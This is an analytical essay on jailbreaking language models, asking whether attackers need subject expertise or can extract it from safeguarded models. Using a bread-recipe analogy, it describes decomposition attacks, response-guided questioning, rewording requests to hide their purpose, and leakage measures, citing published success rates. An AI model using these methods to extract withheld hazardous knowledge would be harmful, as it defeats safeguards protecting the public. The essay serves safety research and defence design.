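# Does a jailbreak attacker need domain expertise, or can the target model supply it?

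## What a jailbreak is and what an attacker has to know

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. It is trained on a great deal of human writing, some of which could help someone do serious harm. Companies that offer these models to the public therefore train them to refuse certain requests. A model with this training, usually with further protections around it, is called a safeguarded model. A jailbreak is any technique that gets a safeguarded model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse.

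Researchers who publish jailbreaks usually report how often the jailbreaks work, but much less often establish where the content of a successful answer came from. A person who ends up with correct instructions for a forbidden task may have got them from the safeguarded model, known most of them beforehand, or taken them from another program that helped with the attack. The source determines whether a jailbreak gives people an ability they lacked or only saves effort for people who already had it.

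The question only makes sense because a refusal withholds knowledge without deleting it. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI released on 30 October 2026 to approved organisations only. It has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, with no added training data or fine-tuning. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and got 63.3% right, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right. These are OpenAI's own figures, but because the weights are identical, the additional fifteen points almost certainly come from knowledge that Astra already had and withheld.

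An attacker may have to get past a filter as well as the model's trained refusal, and people commonly use the word "jailbreak" for getting past either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company sells one underlying Claude model under two names. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for high-risk requests. When they block one, Anthropic serves a reply from an older Claude model instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

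### The parties to an attack

The human attacker is trying to get help from a safeguarded model, called the target model. In many recent attacks, the human works through a second model, here called the attacker's model, which writes the questions or assembles the answers. The attacker's model is usually open-weight, meaning anybody can download its weights and run it, and it usually does not refuse requests. It can be quite small. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) used attacker's models of seven and eight billion parameters against a larger target, and one of the two had been safety-trained.

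Experiments add a judge model, which grades whether the final output fulfils the forbidden request. The attack success rate, which most papers report in their abstracts, is the share of test requests for which the judge grades the output as a success. The judge mainly measures results, but it can also become part of the attack. In *The Trojan Knowledge* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the attack stops once the judge grades an output as a success. An attacker outside the laboratory has no such check unless he arranges one, and if he uses a model, its grades are limited by its understanding of the subject.

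### Three kinds of knowledge

As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse all questions about baking bread. What would someone have to know to get a usable recipe out of it?

An attacker might need domain expertise, which is knowledge of the subject of the request. For a request about bread, this would mean knowing that dough needs something to make it rise, the proportion of flour to water, how long to wait and how hot the oven should be. The requests that worry developers are more likely to be about chemistry, biology or computer security.

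Another kind of knowledge is how models behave, such as what tends to trigger a refusal. An experienced baker may know much less about this than someone who has never baked. Discussions of "skilled attackers" often don't separate it from domain expertise, which makes it hard to say exactly what a novice lacks.

Finally, somebody has to be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. A bread recipe with ten times too much salt reads just as fluently as a correct one. The ability to judge an answer overlaps with domain expertise but is not the same, since someone who couldn't have written the recipe can still bake the loaf and taste it. But where a trial is slow, expensive or dangerous, the person has to judge the answer on paper, which requires knowing far more about the subject.

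Current models still leave this kind of work to their users. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's published assessment of those models, quotes a passage about an exercise with teams of participants. In the exercise, Mythos 5.2 showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing literature that was only superficially relevant or overrating how new a small variation was. A specialist would presumably catch many of these errors, but it is much less clear that a beginner would.

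### Where the subject knowledge can come from

The attack on the bread model could produce a complete and correct one-page recipe for a sourdough loaf in several ways.

The human attacker may be a retired baker who supplied every quantity himself and got nothing from the models except tidy sentences. Or he knows nothing, and the attacker's model, which nobody ever trained to refuse questions about bread, could have written the same page before anyone contacted the target. What the attacker's model writes in this way, in reply to the forbidden request and without any contact with the target, is its unaided answer. In another version the attacker's model has only a vague notion of baking, and every number on the page comes from the target, which gave it away in reply to ordinary-looking questions about yeast and ovens. And the recipe may simply come from a cookbook that the human had on the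 shelf or that the attacker's model found online. (Models learned most of what they contain from public text in the first place, so "public sources" has to mean sources that somebody consults in the course of the attack.)

A judge model that reads only the finished page would give it the same grade in all of these stories, but the target's safeguards failed in an important way only in the story where the target supplied the numbers. Real attacks will often be mixtures, with the outline from one place and the details from another. In those cases, it is useful to ask which part the attacker could not have got elsewhere.

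### Direct attacks and decomposition attacks

The type of attack affects how hard it is to trace where the knowledge came from. In a direct attack, the attacker gets the target model to answer the forbidden request. In a decomposition attack, the attacker asks the target model for harmless-looking parts of the forbidden answer and combines them outside that model.

In a direct attack, the target writes the whole recipe, so anything in it that was not in the attacker's prompt came from the target. The recipe may or may not be any good. The attacker needs some knowledge of how models behave, or a ready-made technique from somebody who has that knowledge, but does not need to know how to bake.

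In a decomposition attack, the target never receives the forbidden request or writes the forbidden answer. The attacker's model typically does the writing, and it can fill gaps in the target's replies from its own knowledge without anyone noticing. So the attack success rate can be high whether the target contributed everything or nothing, since, as Glukhov and colleagues point out, the attacker's model may be able to answer the forbidden question correctly on its own.

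Decomposition can be pre-planned or response-guided. A pre-planning attacker chooses all the parts in advance from what he already knows, while a response-guided attacker bases each further question on the target model's answers so far. Wei and colleagues, whose own attack is response-guided, argue that pre-planning demands "significant domain expertise", because an attacker cannot list the parts of an answer without already having a fair idea of it. They add that attackers typically want information they lack, so a realistic attack has to draw on the target's knowledge.

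This claim has some merit, but it is unclear whose expertise Wei and colleagues mean. In their introduction, they write that the attacker structures the earlier, pre-planned attacks by hand, but in their survey of related work, they describe a dedicated model drawing up the plans. If a model does the planning, the human may need no expertise, provided the model has enough. The claim that the attacker needs to know the subject can therefore be true of the human and the attacker's model together but false of the human alone. Assessing what a novice can do requires separating the human's expertise from that of the attacker's model.

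Glukhov and colleagues draw a related distinction by asking what counts as success. An attacker of the kind they call a security adversary wants to force a particular forbidden output, and either gets it or does not. Their inferential adversary wants to learn something, and may succeed without the target ever producing a sentence that anyone would object to. For the second kind a yes-or-no grade is the wrong measure. They propose to look at how much the attacker's model has gained, using multiple-choice questions for which the right option is known. Let p be the probability that the attacker's model gives to the right option before the attack, and p′ the probability it gives afterwards. The leakage is then

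p′ × log(p′ / p).

The logarithm measures how far the attack moved the model towards the right option. Glukhov and colleagues multiply it by p′ because a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 should count for more than a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, although the ratio is the same.

In the bread case, an attacker's model with no relevant knowledge would assign a probability of 0.25 to the correct answer on a four-option question about oven temperature. If questioning the target raises that probability to 0.9, the leakage is about 1.15 (using natural logarithms). If the probability rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the leakage is about 0.11, less than a tenth as much. Judged only by its final answer, the attacker's model would look equally successful in both cases.

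The leakage measure improves on the bare success rate because it subtracts what the attacker's model could already supply, but its formula leaves out what the human knew. Leakage can be large even if the human already knew the oven temperature, or small even if he had no idea and learned it from his own open-weight model.

### Why developers care about the attacker's expertise

Developers decide how dangerous a model is partly by asking whom it could help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets out which capabilities require the company to add safeguards, with two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches High if it can give "novice" actors meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if, once connected to tools and equipment,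 it can carry out the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a High model to outsiders, and if a model reaches Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so the word is slightly misleading. In the bread case, a novice would be someone who has worked in a kitchen but never made a loaf. The help also has to be counterfactual, measured against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. This baseline is unusual for the present question because it excludes capable open-weight models released since then. A recipe that the attacker's model could have written unaided today may therefore still count as help that a novice would not have had.

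The person's expertise does not play this role in every field. OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds describe what the model can find, build or execute, and don't mention novices or experts.

This wording dates from April 2025 and may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that a revision was under way, but the April 2025 version was still in use in late October, going by Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). The concern with beginners isn't only a product of this wording, since Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's worry about "novice uplift" well before the models described above existed. Uplift means how much better someone does at a task with a model than with the other sources available to them.

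Anthropic also uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 relates CB-1 to the synthesis of non-novel weapons and CB-2 to that of novel ones. It places Opus 5.5 at CB-1 only, partly because weaknesses limit the model's ability to "substitute for scarce human expertise". *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from the outside policy tracker ConductAtlas, records that Anthropic first described CB-2 as help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, then reworded it to require that the model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but to an outsider it looks like a higher bar, since helping experts is easier than replacing them. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2 and decided that it does not reach CB-2 either. thezvi agrees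 with the decision but complains that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what result would have led to the opposite one.

These thresholds are why it matters where the knowledge in a jailbreak comes from. If an attack on a safeguarded model works only for people who already know the subject, it adds little to the danger that OpenAI's High threshold describes, even if its success rate is high. If the target model supplies the missing expertise, the same success rate means that the safeguards are failing at their main purpose. If the knowledge comes from the attacker's model, stricter refusals in the target will not help much, because the attacker didn't need the target.

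A jailbreak that requires expertise can still be dangerous. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The company's wording does not make clear what the scientists intended. But the safeguards evidently have to stop some people with scientific training, and those people could carry out a jailbreak that only a specialist can use.

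## The view that the attacker must bring the expertise

On one view, the attacker supplies the expertise in nearly all dangerous jailbreaks, because someone who doesn't already know the subject won't get anything usable, however many refusals they get past.

The strongest argument for this view is that a novice can fail at three stages, each of which may require domain expertise: planning what to ask for, judging whether the replies are right, and putting them to use.

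### Where a novice would fail

Suppose a target model refuses to give out bread recipes, and an attacker who has never seen anyone bake tries to collect one through harmless-looking questions. He will probably ask about flour, water and ovens. He won't ask how long dough has to rise, because he doesn't know that it rises. The target could answer all his questions correctly and his loaf would still be dense and flat. Skill at avoiding refusals wouldn't help him, since the target never refused any of his questions.

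A direct attack avoids the planning problem, because the target decides what goes into the recipe, but expertise may still help the attacker word the request. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) sorted forbidden requests into simple ones, which anyone could write, and complex ones, whose technical language normally takes domain expertise. Without any jailbreak, 15 open-weight models gave harmful answers to an average of about 50% of the complex requests and 39% of the simple ones. This supports the view somewhat. But the sorting relied on a language model and a readability formula, so "complex" may partly mean "full of difficult words". The two groups also contain different requests, and models may be less likely to refuse the things that the complex ones ask for.

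Recognising a correct answer is harder when the target gives it in pieces. For example, the target might say in one conversation that dough rises in an hour, and in another that a pinch of yeast is enough for a loaf. Both can be true, but dough that rises in an hour contains much more yeast, and dough with only a pinch needs most of a day. A baker would notice the conflict, but a novice would have no reason to suspect either statement. Wei and colleagues report a related problem with their human graders, engineers and computer scientists who tended to be too lenient about answers in chemistry and biology.

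Someone then has to carry out the model's instructions, much as a baker follows a recipe. A bread recipe may call for kneading until the dough feels smooth and springs back, which is nearly useless to anyone who has never felt such dough. When the loaf comes out flat, the novice can ask the target model why, but he has to describe what went wrong without knowing which details matter. Laboratory trials are needed to measure how much this matters for tasks other than baking.

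Answers from a jailbroken model can be hard to use, as can any written source. This difficulty limits what a novice gains from a jailbreak, but it doesn't show whether the attacker or the target supplied the knowledge. Planning is different because an attacker who didn't know enough to plan would be unable to get the knowledge out of the target at all.

### The dilemma of pre-planned decomposition

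Wei and colleagues argue that the planning problem creates a "fundamental paradox" for pre-planned decomposition. In their view, an attacker who doesn't know the subject well enough will divide a specialised task wrongly and the attack will fail, while one who does know it well enough hardly needs the jailbreak.

The argument is neat, but I think it proves less than it appears to.

It treats expertise as something a person either has or lacks, when most people who know anything about a subject know some of it.

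Someone who has often watched a friend bake knows that a baker mixes the dough, lets it rise, shapes it and puts it in the oven, so he can write a sensible question about each of these four steps. But he can't answer any of them with numbers, such as amounts, times or temperatures. The target model's replies give him most of the recipe, so the jailbreak is very useful to him.

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) had already argued, more narrowly, that an attacker who can produce the forbidden output himself gains nothing by combining models. That is nearly true by definition. But producing the output takes much more knowledge than dividing the task, and Wei and colleagues' argument works only if the two take nearly the same knowledge. Jones and colleagues also allow for an attacker who wants to automate the work, and he could benefit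 even if he knows the subject.

Some invented numbers show how much room there is in between. Suppose a usable recipe depends on eight points, and the attacker has the same independent chance of thinking to ask about each. The chance that his plan covers all eight is then that number to the eighth power:

- at 50% per point, 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.004, or about one plan in 250;
- at 90% per point, 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43;
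- at 99% per point, 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92.

Wei and colleagues are right that gaps in knowledge add up quickly. Still, the attacker at 90% has a fair chance of getting a complete plan, even if he doesn't know the answer to any of his questions. The calculation also somewhat underestimates his chances, since a reply about oven temperature may well mention that the dough should have risen first, even if he didn't ask.

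Experiments can test the claim that an ignorant attacker will plan badly. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, prepared 50 multiple-choice biology questions that weak open-weight models nearly always got wrong and that a safety-trained model refused. One of the weak models then divided each question into harmless-looking parts, sent them to a stronger target model and worked out an answer from the replies. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the target, it got 41.6% right, against 3.0% when the researchers asked Claude directly. With GPT-5 the figures were 45.3% and 1.3%. The direct scores are low because the targets mostly refused, so the fairer comparison is with the weak model's own score, which was close to random guessing. Even by that comparison, the weak model asked useful questions without knowing the answers.

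Brown and colleagues then trained the planner to get better at dividing harmless questions into parts, and let it ask about more parts. Success rose on six of the seven targets, although the planner still lacked the knowledge to answer the original questions. Planning therefore seems to be partly a general skill that a model can improve without learning more about the subject.

The planner didn't have to work out what to ask about, because each question came in specialist terms with the possible answers attached. In the bread example, this is like starting from "which of these four temperatures suits a sourdough loaf?" when the novice has only "I want bread". The experiment is strong evidence against the dilemma for narrow questions, but much weaker evidence against it for whole tasks, where the attacker has to discover what the steps are, as a novice baker has to learn that dough must rise.

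Wei and colleagues' own results also pose a problem for their argument. A pre-planned attack, run for comparison, fully succeeded on more than three quarters of the requests in one of their two test sets, according to the judge. This is consistent with the dilemma only if most of those successes were redundant, which is possible, because the attacker's model could satisfy the judge on 98 of the 126 requests without any target. They also object that a fixed plan fails when the target refuses one part. That may be true, but the objection is about inflexibility, and an expert with a fixed plan would have the same trouble.

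How far the dilemma holds depends on the task. If the outline is common knowledge and only the details are scarce, an attacker can plan well and still learn a great deal from the target. But if working out the outline takes specialist knowledge, Wei and colleagues are probably right that an attacker who plans alone must already have that expertise.

### Feeding subject knowledge to an attack

If attackers need domain knowledge, adding it to attacks should make them work better. Tu, Pan and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to use knowledge this way in *Knowledge-to-Jailbreak*. They trained a model, which they called a jailbreak-generator, to turn a passage about a subject into an attack prompt.

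They built the training data by matching each of 12,974 existing prompts with a related Wikipedia passage. Without the passage, fewer than 5% of the prompts got a sufficiently harmful answer from a small Llama 2 model, compared with about 30% with it.

This evidence that knowledge matters is weaker than it looks, because Tu and colleagues did not try the same prompts with irrelevant passages. Any additional text might have made the model less likely to refuse. One of their own examples suggests this. The generator took a passage about an old video game and produced a prompt asking for something unrelated to the game, and at least one target complied even though the passage supplied no relevant expertise.

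The main test compared the generator with two general attack methods on eight targets, using subjects that were absent from its training. The generator had the highest average success rate on five of the eight, ranging from 15% on GPT-4 to 68% on Vicuna, a small open-weight model. (These figures come from the paper's results table, which gives 22% for GPT-3.5 where the running text gives 80%.) Tu and colleagues gave the same passages to the other two methods, so the comparison can show which method uses a passage better, but not whether an attack needs one.

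They also compared the generator with two "human experts", who wrote their own prompts from 100 Wikipedia articles on chemistry. The experts had computer science degrees and at least a year of work on language model safety, and they didn't need to know any chemistry beyond what was in the articles. The generator and the experts did about equally well on seven of the eight targets. If anything, this result counts slightly against the view that attackers must bring domain expertise. But the grades measured how harmful the answers seemed, and nobody checked whether a chemist could have used them.

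The later paper *StealthGraph* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes it easier to separate the effect of knowledge from that of wording. The researchers had a model write harmful requests about medicine, finance, law and education, using specialist content drawn automatically from a public database. When the requests stated their purpose openly, they succeeded only about 15% of the time on average across six targets. Three general collections of harmful requests scored 5%, 7% and 24% on the same targets, so specialist content gave no clear advantage. When a model reworded the requests to make their purpose less obvious, the average rose to about 62%. Some of that rewording also drew on the database, so specialist knowledge may have contributed to the increase, but it plainly wasn't enough by itself.

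This also suggests that technical language may explain Shukla and colleagues' result by obscuring what the request is for. If so, an attacker benefits from sounding like a specialist, whether or not he is one.

### A model in place of the expert

The main objection to this view is that attackers don't need the expertise themselves, because an open-weight model that doesn't refuse can do much of what a human expert would do.

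There is evidence that a model can supply the expertise, particularly at the planning stage. Jones and colleagues noted that some tasks are hard for people to divide, and had a weak model divide them. Brown and colleagues used a planner with only seven billion parameters. Shukla and colleagues produced many of their complex requests by having a general-purpose model rewrite simple ones, so the wording that supposedly requires expertise took them very little effort, and the person sending such a request might not understand it.

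This reply only shifts the need for expertise from the human attacker to the attacker's model, which still has to know enough to ask the right questions. The same dilemma therefore applies to the model. One that knows the whole subject could write the recipe without the target's help, while one that doesn't know dough has to rise will leave that step out of the plan. As with people, the interesting cases are models that know part of the subject. Wei and colleagues used a capable open-weight model and say that how capable it has to be remains an open question.

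This is still a large concession, because a person may need years to acquire expertise, while a model's knowledge is available to everyone on the day of its release. The requirement also becomes easier to meet each time someone publishes a better open-weight model, which is one reason Jones and colleagues want developers to keep testing their systems after release.

The attacker's own model substitutes less well for expertise when he needs to recognise correct answers. A novice who can't check the target's answer can't check his own model's either. He could see whether the two agree. Brown and colleagues did something similar when they kept only questions on which several strong models gave the same answer, treating agreement as a sign of correctness. But an attacker's model is usually weaker than those, and models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake.

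Relying on the target model for expertise works least well when the attacker has to put the answer to use. A model can describe at length how properly kneaded dough feels, for example, but a novice still has to learn the feel by handling dough.

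## The view that the target model supplies the expertise

The opposite view is that an attacker can start out knowing almost nothing about the subject, because the target model contains the knowledge and will reveal most of it in pieces.

According to this view, training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place. Facts about a subject are connected, so the answers a target gives carry information about the ones it withholds. Each answer can also show a novice what to ask next. Someone who holds this view can agree that planning an attack in advance takes expertise, but the novice baker who had never heard of rising dough could have learned about it from an early reply.

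### Refusing without forgetting

Developers' own documents support the claim that the knowledge is still there. Anthropic, in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Since Fable and Mythos share their weights, whatever knowledge lies behind that judgement is in the public model too, and only the safeguards keep a novice from it. (They may do so quite well, since Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.)

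In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT2-medium to produce less abusive text, then looked inside the model to see what this kind of training changes. They found that the model kept the abilities behind the abuse and learned to bypass them, and a simple change brought the abuse back. But GPT2-medium is tiny by current standards, and abusive language is more of a habit than a body of facts, so the finding applies to expertise only by analogy.

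Survey answers are closer to factual knowledge. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) put 864 questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa to 26 models and compared the answers with surveys. When a model refused, the researchers examined the probabilities it had assigned to the possible answers at the start of its reply. On the 29 questions that safety training was most likely to affect, these hidden answers scored 0.718 for closeness to the surveys, and the answers that models gave freely scored 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match.

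That gap is small, and the questions a model refuses may differ from the ones it answers. Two other results are more persuasive. In one model, refusals of the sensitive questions rose from 9% to 36% over successive stages of training, while its remaining answers were no less accurate. When the researchers suppressed the internal signal that drives refusals, they got the withheld answers.

Still, a refusal doesn't prove that a model has the knowledge. On nine of the 29 questions, the models readily gave wrong answers, so there was no accurate answer to extract. When Zahraei and colleagues repeated the test on an expanded set of 222 questions, the average advantage of the hidden answers did not hold on the added questions. Whether a target has knowledge it withholds has to be checked separately for each subject.

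Developers may even have a reason to leave dangerous knowledge in their models. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) trained models to refuse hazardous questions, and also to predict the answers whenever a special marker was present. The provider leaves this marker out in normal use. They varied the share of those answers that were correct from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing hazardous questions while still answering related harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs). If this holds more widely, developers who want precise refusals will want to keep the hazardous knowledge in the model.

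Knowledge that stays in a model does not necessarily resurface unprompted. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes earlier work suggesting that later training often suppresses unwanted knowledge and behaviour without robustly removing it. But the paper's own models did not return to their earlier behaviour when they were trained further on harmless material. An attacker still has to draw the knowledge out, and the argument that the model supplies the expertise does not apply if the developer has successfully removed that knowledge.

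### How permitted answers lead to forbidden ones

Suppose the target refuses to give the oven temperature for a sourdough loaf, but will answer that sourdough needs an oven 50 degrees hotter than sponge cake does. In another conversation, it will answer that sponge cake bakes at 180 °C. Neither reply alone gives someone who knows nothing about baking the temperature for sourdough, but together they give 230 °C. There is no obvious reason for a filter that checks each reply separately to block either.

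Wei and colleagues argue that a model's knowledge is interconnected, so an attacker can rebuild a restricted fact from related facts that the model provides freely.

Lee, Han and Yun found a similar overlap in how one model internally represented hazardous biology questions and ordinary virology questions. About 43% of the ordinary questions fell within the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. After training with refusals alone, the model refused 97 of the 166 ordinary questions. Their own method reduced that to 33, so the overlap doesn't make selective refusal impossible. But an attacker using decomposition wants questions that are close to forbidden ones and still get answered.

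The connections also help with planning, because a novice can learn from each answer what to ask next. A novice who wants bread might begin by asking how bread differs from a cracker. The reply will probably mention yeast and rising, so he can then ask how long dough takes to rise, and that reply may mention temperature.

This changes the arithmetic of planning. Take a recipe with eight essential points, and a novice who can ask about only one of them. If each reply has a 90% chance of bringing up the next point, he will reach all eight with probability 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If two separate replies could each bring up the next point with that chance, he will miss it only 1% of the time, and the probability of reaching all eight rises to 0.99⁷, about 93%. What matters most is how densely the subject is connected, and the attacker's initial knowledge matters much less. (These are invented numbers,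 and they assume that he recognises which of the many things in a reply are worth following up.)

Wei and colleagues call the target a "knowledge oracle", meaning a source that the attacker consults for what he doesn't know. They count the requests that the attacker's model solved only with the target's help, and they also compare their response-guided attack with a pre-planned one. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, the pre-planned attack fully succeeded on 79% and 81% of requests in the two test sets, while the response-guided attack succeeded on 96% and 97%. Because both attacks used the same attacker's model, they attribute the difference to knowledge that the target supplied.

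The comparison is weaker than this suggests, because only the response-guided attack could retry with a judge model checking each attempt. It had up to five attempts, and the same judge model produced the final grades. The response-guided attack typically succeeded on 80% to 95% of requests on its first attempt, so part of its advantage came from retries.

An attacker can learn about the subject from a reply, or he can learn merely that the target refuses a certain wording and that he should try another. Only the first kind of learning supports the oracle claim, and a comparison of success rates can't distinguish the two.

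### A measure of what the attacker learns

Glukhov and colleagues give the view its most exact form. Their inferential adversary, who wants to learn something, starts with beliefs about the answer to a forbidden question. He puts some number of questions to the target and revises those beliefs. The simple leakage formula, p′ × log(p′ / p), covers a forbidden question with one right option. The general version allows for several answers that the developer wants to withhold:

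L = Σ p(a | h) × log( p(a | h) / p(a) ), added up over every answer a in the set A.

The symbols mean the following:

- A is the set of answers to the forbidden question that would give the attacker dangerous knowledge, and a is any one of them;
- h is the record of the attacker's exchanges with the target, made up of k questions and the k replies to them;
- p(a) is the probability that the attacker gives to answer a before the exchanges;
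- p(a | h) is the probability that he gives to it afterwards;
- Σ means that the terms for all the answers in A are added together;
- L is the "impermissible information leakage".

The inferential adversary chooses his k questions to make L as large as possible.

Answers outside A don't count. If the attacker comes to believe from the target's answers that bread bakes at 90 °C, he has become more confident but has learned nothing the developer wanted to withhold. If this lowers his belief in the right temperature, L is negative.

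Leakage depends on the attacker's initial beliefs, so the same replies can leak a great deal to one reader and almost nothing to another. With a single right answer, the leakage L can never exceed log(1 / p), the value it takes when the attacker ends up certain. An attacker who knows less can therefore learn more from the target. With base-2 logarithms, the maximum is 2 bits for someone who starts at p = 0.25 and only 0.23 bits for someone who starts at p = 0.85.

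Glukhov and colleagues tested this with 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that a filter would have blocked if asked directly. The target was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The attacker used one of two small models to send it six harmless-looking questions in two rounds, and had the first replies before the second round. On the biology questions, leakage averaged 0.95 with one small model and 0.59 with the other, compared with 0.43 and 0.28 for a direct attack using the same models. (With natural logarithms, a model whose confidence in the right option rises from 25% to 81% scores about 0.95.) The chemistry figures were lower, and with one of the small models the difference from the direct attack could easily have been chance.

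These results support the view, with two reservations. The researchers left out questions on which the attacker's model was already nearly certain. That is reasonable if the aim is to study ignorant attackers, but it raises the average improvement. They also compared the model's immediate guess with the answer it gave after breaking the question down and working through the parts. Some of the improvement may have come from that work, which a model can do without a target.

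### What a novice and an expert learn from the same replies

Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, makes the difference between readers easier to see. It is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all possible answers, in bits, where p is the probability of each answer. Entropy is 2 bits for four equally likely answers and 0 when one answer is certain.

For example, a novice and an expert are asked how long a particular dough should rise, with four possible answers. The novice has no idea, so he gives each answer a probability of 0.25. The expert bakes often and gives the right answer 0.85 and each of the others 0.05. Both then read the same replies from the target.

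| Reader | Before | After | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 2 bits | 0.85 bits | 1.15 bits |
| Expert | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.85 bits | 0.24 bits | 0.61 bits |

The novice gains nearly twice as much as the expert. On this one question, the target's replies bring him to exactly the level the expert had already reached through years of baking.

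The expert in the table is a little cautious. If he gave the replies the same weight as the novice did, his probability would be about 0.99 and his gain about 0.75 bits, which is still much less than the novice's.

The leakage measure gives a wider gap because it counts only the change in the probability of the right answer. The result is 0.85 × log₂(0.85 / 0.25), or about 1.50 bits, for the novice and 0.97 × log₂(0.97 / 0.85), or about 0.18 bits, for the expert, so by this measure the novice learns about eight times as much.

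A third reader, who is sure of a wrong rising time, does worse than the novice. He gives that time a probability of 0.97 and each of the other answers 0.01. If he weighs the replies as the novice did, his belief in the right answer rises only to about 0.15. So the target model is most useful to someone who is aware that he lacks the answer.

The example favors the target in some respects. It assumes that the replies are correct and that the novice trusts them to the right degree. It also gives him the four answer options, which the weak models had in Brown and colleagues' biology test. Even then, the novice gains more than the expert but remains less accurate. If a recipe depended on eight independent questions of this kind, the novice would get all of them right with probability 0.85⁸, about 27%, and the expert with probability 0.97⁸, about 78%.

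### A defence and what it costs

If harmless-looking answers leak forbidden knowledge, a developer has to limit what an attacker can infer from them as well as what they openly say. Glukhov and colleagues propose a limit on the expected leakage, which is the probability-weighted average of L over all the records h that a given set of questions might produce. A defence meets the limit if the expected leakage is at most a chosen amount ε for every possible set of k questions and every starting belief the developer wants to guard against.

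Their example of such a defence is randomised response, borrowed from a technique that protects people's privacy in surveys. With probability t, the user receives the target's real reply. Otherwise he receives something that carries no information, such as an empty message. For a limit on a single question, the developer sets

t = ε / E,

where E is the largest expected leakage that any one question could cause without the defence. If E is already below ε, then t is 1 and every reply goes through.

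If a novice could learn 1.5 bits about bread from the answer to one question, and the developer will tolerate 0.3 bits, then t is 0.2 and the target answers one time in five. An honest pastry cook who asks the same question also gets an answer one time in five, and Glukhov and colleagues prove that the average usefulness of the replies is multiplied by t.

But an attacker can ask again. Ten tries at t = 0.2 give an 89% chance of at least one real reply. To keep ten tries within 0.3 bits in total, the developer can allow only 0.03 bits per try, and the target then gives a real reply one time in fifty.

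Even that calculation assumes that the replies don't combine like the ones about sponge cake and sourdough. In general, a defence that limits each reply to ε limits k replies to

k × ε + D,

where D measures how far the replies depend on one another once the forbidden answer is fixed. D is zero if they are independent in this sense. In the oven example each reply leaks nothing by itself, so ε could be zero, and the entire leak is in D. A limit on single replies wouldn't stop it.

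Other defences might be less crude, so Glukhov and colleagues also prove a bound on usefulness that covers every defence meeting the limit. Let U be how much an honest user learns, on average, about her own question. Then

U ≤ ε + R + S.

R is how uncertain someone who already knew the forbidden answer would still be about her question. S is how much an attacker would learn from the same reply about answers outside the forbidden set. The bound has to hold for whichever forbidden question and attacker make R + S smallest.

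For someone who wants help with a poem, R is large because a bread recipe contains no information about poetry, so the bound barely limits what they can learn. For a pizza maker who wants to know how long her dough should rise, R may be close to zero. In that case, she can learn little more than ε unless the reply also teaches the attacker something permitted. The bound mainly restricts honest people whose work is close to the forbidden subject.

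The proof is a good reason to doubt that any filter could stop this kind of learning without making the model less useful. It is much less help in estimating how much usefulness would be lost. To set t, a developer would have to find the worst question anyone could ask and choose how ignorant an attacker to plan for, which the proof doesn't determine. Protecting against every possible degree of ignorance would mean withholding almost everything, because the ceiling log(1 / p) grows without limit as p shrinks.

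### Isolated secrets and the need to reason

Wei and colleagues concede that an attacker can't rebuild every kind of secret this way, because their method assumes that the forbidden answer has related information that is harmless. Their example of an "atomic" secret, which has no such related information, is a private cryptographic key. They say the same may be true of tightly compartmentalized knowledge.

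A bakery's door code is a secret of this kind. If all 10,000 four-digit codes are equally likely, an outsider has about 13.3 bits of uncertainty. Asking the target any number of questions about baking won't reduce that, because no fact about baking makes one code more likely than another. Such questions can help him find the right rising time for a dough, because the temperature, the amount of yeast and the look of the dough each narrow it down.

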